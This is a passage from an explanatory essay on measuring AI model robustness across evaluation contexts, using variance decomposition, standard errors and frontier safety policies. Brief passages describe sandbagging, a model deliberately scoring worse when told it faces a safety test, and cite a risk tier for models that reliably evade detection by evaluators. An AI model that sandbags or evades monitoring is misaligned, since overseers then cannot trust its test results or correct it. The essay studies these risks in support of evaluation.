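If developers know all six contexts, they can prepare a model for each one, and the test no longer shows how the model copes with an unexpected change. The tester could publish contexts A, B, C and F but keep D, E and the 20 games secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a new official programme that keeps its test data from developers for the same reason.

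The tester also needs material for finding each model's best prompt and settings. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using two to five test items for exploration, 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation, with no overlap. It calls tuning on the data used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. In this test, tuning should use games that are not in the final evaluation, and only the four published contexts.

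Each model should get the same amount of tuning, for example 40 trial runs and three working days. The resulting settings may differ between models, but the scoring must be identical. The tester then freezes the settings for all six contexts. Otherwise someone could adjust the prompt whenever a context caused trouble, and the result would partly measure that person's skill at fixing prompts. Equal tuning doesn't guarantee that each model's abilities are drawn out equally well, because a company knows its own model better than an outsider does, but a record of everything the tester tried lets readers judge how fair the comparison was.

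### Divide the variation into its sources

After 360 runs, the tester has a pile of scores that differ for several reasons. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, separates those reasons. It treats the score on game $t$ in context $c$ on run $r$ as a sum:

$$Y_{tcr}=\mu+T_t+C_c+(TC)_{tc}+e_{tcr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and each of the other terms has its own variance. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the variances are as follows:

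| Source | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Games, $\sigma_t^2$ | 0.04 | Pairs is harder than most of the games in every context |
| Contexts, $\sigma_c^2$ | 0.01 | Keeping only notes lowers the score in every game |
| Interaction, $\sigma_{tc}^2$ | 0.03 | The dots cause trouble in Pairs but not in other games |
| Repeated runs, $\sigma_r^2$ | 0.02 | The model fails a game that it solved an hour earlier |

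The run variance measures unreliability. A lack of robustness can appear in the context variance or in the interaction. The interaction is easy to overlook because the average might not change if a new display made half the games harder and the other half easier. Hardy and colleagues found signs of this. The choice of harness strongly affected which tasks a system solved, but no harness was better overall.

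The tester can't observe the variances directly but can work them out from mean squares. To get the mean square for contexts, for instance, the tester takes the variance of the six context averages and multiplies it by the 60 scores behind each average. Some of the variation between those averages comes from the interaction and from luck, so the calculation has to remove that part. On average, the variances above would give these mean squares:

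| Mean square | What it contains | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | $\sigma_r^2$ | 0.02 |
| Interaction | $\sigma_r^2+3\sigma_{tc}^2$ | 0.11 |
| Contexts | $\sigma_r^2+3\sigma_{tc}^2+60\sigma_c^2$ | 0.71 |
| Games | $\sigma_r^2+3\sigma_{tc}^2+18\sigma_t^2$ | 0.83 |

The tester works backwards from the values to estimate the variances. The interaction variance is (0.11 − 0.02)/3 = 0.03, the context variance is (0.71 − 0.11)/60 = 0.01, and the game variance is (0.83 − 0.11)/18 = 0.04. Chance sometimes makes such an estimate negative, and testers usually set it to zero.

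### Why six contexts beat eighteen repeats

With $n_t$ games, $n_c$ contexts and $n_r$ runs of each combination, the standard error of the model's average score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_t^2}{n_t}+\frac{\sigma_c^2}{n_c}+\frac{\sigma_{tc}^2}{n_t n_c}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{n_t n_c n_r}}$$

This formula applies if the conclusion is to hold for other games and other contexts like the ones in the test. Compare two ways to spend 360 runs on the same 20 games:

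| Contribution to the squared error | Six contexts, three runs each | One context, 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.04/20 = 0.00200 | 0.04/20 = 0.00200 |
| Contexts | 0.01/6 = 0.00167 | 0.01/1 = 0.01000 |
| Interaction | 0.03/120 = 0.00025 | 0.03/20 = 0.00150 |
| Runs | 0.02/360 = 0.00006 | 0.02/360 = 0.00006 |
| Total | 0.00397 | 0.01356 |
| Standard error | 0.063 | 0.116 |

With the same number of runs, the standard error is almost twice as large with one context as with six. A tester who used one context can't see this, because the usual calculation is based only on how much scores vary between games. It would give a standard error of about 0.060, slightly lower than that of the six-context design, and a 95% interval based on it would contain the true average only about 68% of the time.

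Playing more games in the same context would make the false confidence worse. With 200 games in one context, the calculated error shrinks to 0.019, but the real error stays above 0.10 because the choice of context adds as much error as before. The supposed 95% interval would then contain the true value only about 28% of the time. Messing found the same pattern in simulations of evaluations that use a single prompt and a single AI judge. In his analyses of real safety ratings and political labels, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

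If the tester wants a conclusion about only these six contexts, the context term drops out and the standard error falls to 0.048. This is legitimate, but the tester then can't claim that the result holds in other contexts.

Using more games with fewer repeats would also lower the standard error. If 60 games were each run once in each of six contexts, the 360 runs would give a standard error of 0.050, but the tester could no longer separate the interaction from luck. Thirty games with two runs in each context is a reasonable compromise, with a standard error of 0.057. More games also require more human testing, which the formula doesn't include.

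The largest source of variance differs a lot between tests. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of AI judge accounted for 44% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, about 80% came from the questions. He therefore recommends a small pilot before the main test. A pilot of five games in all six contexts, with two runs each, would take 60 runs and would at least show whether to use the remaining runs to cover more games or more contexts.

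### Comparing models with each other and with people

When the aim is to rank models, a context that lowers every score equally does no harm. The trouble comes from harnesses that suit some models better than others. Let $\sigma_M^2$ be the variance of lasting differences between models and $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance of these special advantages. With $n_a$ harnesses and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability measure that Hardy and colleagues use can reach at most

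$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one harness and 0.8 with four. On the nine benchmarks, even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, reliability would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153.

To compare the model with people, the tester similarly subtracts the average human score from the model's score for each game in each context and analyses the differences. If renaming the keys lowers both scores by seven points, the difference stays the same. But the tester should use the same action baseline in every context. If the baseline came from new people in each context, a change that slowed everyone down would not show up in the scores.

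The main weakness of the calculation is that six contexts give only a rough idea of how much contexts vary. If the estimated context variance were 0.01, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.003 to 0.07. Using so few contexts can leave a conclusion very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) crossed five models with four harnesses and four safety benchmarks. Its estimate of how well the models' positions would generalise was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The estimates of Hardy and colleagues have a similar weakness, since each of the nine benchmarks used only two or three harnesses.

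*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) ran the same analysis on both real data and artificial data with no effect of the kind being studied. That safeguard would suit this test too. If artificial scores with no context effect often produce an estimate of 0.01, the tester shouldn't make much of a 0.01 estimate from real scores.

The method also needs an adjustment if each run is scored as just a success or a failure. Variances shrink as success rates approach 0% or 100%, so a model that fails almost everything can look robust. Hardy and colleagues avoid this by modelling the odds of success instead of the raw scores.

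### Report every context

A single average would conceal most of what the test found. The main result should be a table like this one, with invented scores that fit the variances above:

| Context | Model's score (%) | People's score (%) | Cost per model run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 81 | 55 | $300 |
| B: new look and wording | 79 | 54 | $300 |
| C: renamed keys | 74 | 48 | $320 |
| D: grey dots (secret) | 63 | 46 | $380 |
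| E: long history and test notice (secret) | 71 | 53 | $410 |
| F: notes only | 52 | no equivalent | $450 |

The human scores include people who failed. A person's attempt costs $23, while a model run costs $360 on average, or $129,600 for all 360 runs. The model averages 70% across the six contexts, with a standard deviation of 11 points between contexts, and its worst context is F. If the six contexts are treated as a sample from a wider range, the margin of error on that average is at least 12 points.

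The original claim was that the model beats the average adult in any general-purpose harness. It holds in the first five contexts, where the model leads by 17 to 26 points. In context F, the model scores slightly lower than people do under ordinary conditions, so the claim has to exclude harnesses that keep only notes.

It is harder to say whether the model is less robust than people. The dots lowered the model's score by 18 points and people's by nine. That nine-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points, so it could be chance. Settling the question would take around 50 games instead of 20.

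The secret contexts are not very informative either. The model averages 71.5% in the four published contexts and 67% in the two secret ones, but with so few contexts, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points. Adding more secret contexts would help. Testing a second model in the same six contexts would also help, because any difference in difficulty between the published and secret contexts would affect both models.

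The worst score also needs some caution, because the lowest of six scores is low partly by chance. Even if contexts made no difference on average, the lowest score would typically be about five points below the mean. The tester can check for this by running the worst context again on new games.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) measures robustness by dividing the score in a changed context by the original score and capping the result at 1. For the dots, this gives 0.78 for the model and 0.84 for people. The ratio is useful only alongside the scores, because a model that scores 20% in every context gets a perfect 1. The cap also hides any improvement caused by the change.

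The report should state what each margin of error covers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, for example, states that its intervals cover the choice of test items but not the wording of the prompt. Readers also need the scores for each game, the number of runs, the tuning budget, the settings and the reasons for excluding any run. The tester can preregister most of this, committing to it before the first run, so that nobody can later drop a context because its results are inconvenient.

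### Limits of the design

The formula treats the six contexts as a random sample from a larger population, but no defined population of ways to present a grid game exists. Six contexts that differed only in their shade of blue would give a context variance near zero, while six chosen to confuse models would give a very large one. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) assumes, reasonably, that three styles of prompt are a sample from "a broader universe of commonly used strategies".

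Testers can more reasonably generalize beyond the six contexts if they draw harnesses and prompts from records of how customers use the model, or if they ask two teams to list contexts independently. If the two teams' results differ widely, the stated range of contexts was too vague. If testers take neither step, it is safer to restrict the conclusion to the six contexts.

Testing every combination of eight factors with two versions each would mean testing 256 contexts. Running each of 20 games three times in each context would take 15,360 runs and cost over $5 million at Astra's prices. Most of that money would be wasted. In Messing's safety example, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design he considered cost 120 times as much as the original and reduced the error by only another 5%. A tester can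 instead include each version of each factor in a few well-chosen combinations, and add runs where two factors seem to affect each other.

A change of display may also test perception instead of reasoning. A model may fail Pairs in context B because it can't tell two of the new shapes apart. The tester can check this by showing the model still frames from other games in the same style and asking where each object is. People should take the same test. If the model reads the frames perfectly but still plays worse, it probably has trouble with something other than perception. If it misreads them, the low score is weak evidence of how well it works out rules, though it still matters to a customer who plans to show the model similar pictures.

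## How much weight robustness should get

How much a model's low scores in some contexts should count depends on the purpose of the evaluation. A security team may want to know whether a model could break into a network at all, while an employer wants to know whether it can trust the model to do a job unsupervised.

In an invented example, the task is to learn an unfamiliar booking program by using it. Each program comes in four versions that look different but work the same way. Two models and a group of people try a large number of programs in each version, with these success rates:

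| Version | Model A | Model B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop | 95% | 75% | 70% |
| Tablet | 95% | 75% | 70% |
| Phone | 90% | 75% | 70% |
| Text-only terminal | 20% | 75% | 70% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 70% |

The models tie on the average. A has the best single result, but only B beats people in every version.

### Who picks the context

If someone who wants the model to succeed can pick the context, the model's best result matters most. Suppose the unfamiliar program controls a power station and the user is a saboteur. The saboteur can try A in all four versions and keep the one that works best. A safety team that looked only at averages would rate the two models equally dangerous, although the saboteur would succeed 95% of the time with A and 75% with B.

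A saboteur can also try again, so a low success rate isn't very reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute reports results on a simulated 32-step network attack as the number of runs completed out of ten. If a model completed none of the ten, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. At a 10% success rate, an attacker with ten tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

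Some attacks require consistent success. Suppose a plan has ten stages and any failure raises the alarm. At 95% success per stage, the whole plan works 60% of the time, but at 75% it works only 6% of the time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses severe risks, lists consistent operations among its examples of middle-tier cyber risk. Its middle tier for loss of control covers a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. Robustness is part of the danger in that case because a model can't choose how people monitor it.

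For the general claim that a model outperforms people, an average over the declared contexts is reasonable, provided the tester also reports the spread. Both models lead people by five points on average, but A's scores range from 20% to 95% and B's don't vary at all. The plain average also assumes that all four versions are equally common. If the terminal's share of use is $w$ and the other three versions split the rest equally, A's average in percent is

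$$93.3-73.3\,w$$

A is therefore ahead of B if the terminal accounts for less than 25% of use, and ahead of people if it accounts for less than about 32%. B is ahead of people whatever the shares are.

Robustness matters less to an employer who controls the context in which a model works. A company that uses only desktops should choose A, because A's result on terminals is irrelevant to it. A company with all four versions could give A the first three and leave the terminals to people. If the versions were equally common, A and people together would succeed 87.5% of the time, more often than A, B or people alone. But this works only if the company already knows that A is weak on terminals.

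If the employer can't control the context, performance in the worst likely context deserves the most weight. An average would be enough if the employer knew how often each version came up and the losses added up. But those frequencies may be unknown or may change, and A's failures are concentrated in the terminal version. In a branch office that had only terminals, A would fail at four tasks out of five. Staff who had watched A succeed on desktops might also have stopped checking its work.

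A model can be robust and still not be good enough. If a success saves an amount $g$ and a failure costs $l$, using the model is better than leaving the task undone only when its success rate exceeds

$$\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a failure does four times as much harm as a success does good, a model has to succeed more than 80% of the time to be worth using. A is then worth using in three versions and B in none.

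The employer also has to limit the test to likely contexts, because every system fails in some context. For example, nobody could use a booking program on a screen one pixel wide. One possible rule is to include any context that makes up at least 1% of expected use, plus rarer ones where a failure could injure someone. The employer should choose the rule before seeing the scores.

### What current policies require

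The main safety policies for frontier models give most weight to the context where a model performs best, because they are mostly about dangerous abilities. One is the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's abilities, which can include more computing time, better harnesses, tools, further training and better prompts. These methods must minimise the risk that a test understates the model's abilities or that the model deceives the testers.

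The methods must also match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the company expects customers to use it. Matching a capable attacker means searching for the context in which the model performs best, whereas expected use may include some in which it performs poorly. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers records the use of pass@5 (at least one success in five tries), which suits tests of misuse better than tests of customer service.

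The code is voluntary. According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), an online guide, companies can use other ways to show that they comply with the law, and enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

OpenAI uses its governance framework as the public summary that the code requires. The framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use and misuse, because harnesses and elicitation methods keep improving. A safety team applying this rule to ARC-AGI-3 would set aside Astra's 62.7% and start from the 99.9%.

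OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on internal evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments. Later that month, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a significant number of Astra-related research workloads were still paused until they met a stricter security standard. Waiting for an average over many contexts would have delayed that decision.

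OpenAI holds that certain evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability, but if a result is only a lower bound, a low score can't rule out anything by itself. The tester also needs an estimate of how much better someone else might do. OpenAI adds "appropriate safety margins" for uncertainty, a phrase that leaves their size open.

A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than in real conditions, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose the terminal version of a dangerous task came with a notice that this was a safety test, and A's score dropped to 20% only there. The drop ought to worry the testers, but it would lower A's average and make A look less dangerous. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI plans to respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by using a conservative upper bound on what the model could do if it tried.

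Thorough elicitation takes time, so a company may not be able to do it for every release. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the company's plan to rely on quick "scalable" evaluations and do rigorous "deep dives" less often. That can work if the quick tests are more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem. If they use a poor harness, they may never trigger the deep dive that would have found the problem. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, so these details may change.

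Anthropic's requirements for elicitation have become less specific. Its original 2023 policy set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer. In 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general duty to match the efforts it expected from adversaries, arguing that specific methods go out of date.

The following year's version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still had a separate section on elicitation. Researchers had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from a model on dangerous tasks, even with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers. They had to test versions without safety training, because an attacker might bypass the safeguards or steal the model. They also had to consider what harnesses, further training and expert prompting could add, and informally forecast how much results would improve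 before the next round of tests.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate elicitation requirement. The company instead promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. This leaves room for methods nobody has thought of yet, but makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the investigation was thorough. Outsiders probably should ask, because Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy page that some of its evaluations under the first policy lacked basic techniques, such as generating several answers and keeping the best, or prompting the model to reason step by step, though it believed the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low.

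A model can cross one of Anthropic's current thresholds by being able to replace the company's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would have to do the awkward parts of the job as well as the parts that suit it, so a high score in one favourable context wouldn't be enough.

### Does fragility count against ability?

A critic might say that A never understood the booking programs, because anyone who did could also use them on a terminal. A's defender might reply that the terminal is just a poor interface. OpenAI made a similar case for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose low ARC-AGI-3 scores seemed at odds with its success at other games. It cited Ethan Mollick's demonstration of Sol, running in Codex, beating a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. That is evidence against a general inability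 to learn games, but a single win doesn't show how often the model would succeed, and the game is a sequel, so it may not have been entirely new to the model.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If A can't read the terminal's columns, a general screen reader with no booking rules should restore its score. But if A has only learned that pressing the green button confirms a booking, a screen reader won't help, and A should also fail on a desktop version where the button is blue. Knowing which explanation is right helps predict how A will do in untested contexts and decide whether the problem is worth fixing.

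Robustness doesn't prove understanding either. B might fail on the same quarter of the programs in all four versions because it relies on a shortcut that works equally well in each version.

People also disagree about whether a failure should count if a general memory setting fixes it. It shouldn't count in an assessment of danger, since a determined user will switch the setting on. A safety team may also have to allow for improvements that don't exist yet, which is why Anthropic made its forecasts. For customers, the failure counts until they have the setting. OpenAI recommends that developers move from its older interface to a newer one, but some may not have done so. The newer interface carries over Sol's earlier reasoning automatically if the developer's software passes along the previous response's identifier.

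Suppose A fails on the terminal because it loses its memory, and the setting raises its success rate there from 20% to 90%. If a share $u$ of terminal users have the setting, A's average on the terminal is

$$20+70\,u$$

percent. It passes the human 70% once more than about 71% of those users have the setting. A tester could publish both scores with the current share and update the share later. This doesn't settle whether a general intelligence ought to manage without the setting, as ARC Prize believes, but a customer choosing software doesn't need to settle that.

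Testing in only one context gives that context 100% of the weight. So the objection some people make to averaging over contexts, that the weights are arbitrary, applies to single-context tests too. A tester who used only desktops would find A ahead of B by 20 points, and one who used only terminals would find A behind by 55.

The objection identifies a real problem, since someone who prefers A can raise its average by choosing the contexts. Adding two more desktop versions with different colour schemes, in which A also scores 95%, would lift its average from 75% to almost 82% without any change to the model. Evaluators can guard against this by taking the weights from records of actual use. They can also publish the point at which the conclusion changes, such as the 25% terminal share at which A and B are level, so that readers can judge whether their own share is above or below it. If one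 side leads in every context, as B does against people, the weights don't affect which side wins.

People are fragile too, as Wason's cards showed, and this can change the comparison. Suppose people had scored 80% in the first three versions and 40% on the terminal. Their average would still be 70%, but B would trail them by five points in three of the four versions, and A's deficit on the terminal would shrink from 50 points to 20. A tester who measured people only on desktops and assumed they would score the same elsewhere would make A look much worse than it is.

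Even when people and a model have the same weakness, its practical effect may differ. A human average of 40% on the terminal could include some people who nearly always succeed, and a company could give them the terminal work. Every copy of A has the same weakness, so adding more copies won't help. But a developer can fix the weakness in every copy at once, whereas people have to be trained one by one. So an employer may have good reason to treat the two weaknesses differently, even though the same standard should apply when measuring them.

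### An index, a minimum or a profile

Testers could build robustness into a single index by subtracting a penalty for variation from the average. If the penalty is one standard deviation, B scores 75 and people score 70, while A drops to about 43. Halving the penalty would raise A to 59, and the results don't show which penalty is right.

Such an index can also fall when a model improves. If B's desktop score rose from 75% to 95% and nothing else changed, its average would rise to 80%, but the penalty would lower its index to about 71. A customer would be wrong to prefer the old version. A buyer comparing many models for the same job can avoid this problem by weighting the average by expected use, though that average still hides a very low score in a rare context.

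A minimum requirement doesn't hide such scores. If a model must succeed at least 70% of the time in every version, B passes and A fails. This rule suits a job in which failures are expensive and the employer can't control the context. It is a bad rule for a company with no terminals, which would reject the better model because of a context it never uses. It also treats a model that scores 69% in one version the same as A.

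Chance is a bigger problem for a minimum than for an average. Suppose B's true success rate is 75% on every version, and a tester gives it 40 independent attempts at each. B has about an 18% chance of scoring below 70% on any one version, and about a 55% chance of doing so on at least one of the four. With 20 versions, it would almost certainly fail at least one. Giving B 400 attempts at each of the four would reduce the risk to about 4%. Without enough attempts, a minimum favours developers who declare as few contexts as possible.

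Publishing a profile, with a score for each context, preserves the most information. Readers can average the four scores with their own weights or apply their own minimum, but they can't tell from 75% alone that A fails on terminals. OpenAI published a partial profile in the system card for GPT-5.6, its report on the model's abilities and safety. The card plots performance as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of giving a single score.

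But varying one factor can leave out others that matter more. For Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a curve across reasoning effort from only one of ARC Prize's two harnesses would mislead readers about how the model performs with the other.

A profile also lets readers quote whichever score they like, and the highest one makes the best headline. Publishing each context's expected share of use next to its score would make selective quoting harder, as would marking the likely context with the lowest score.
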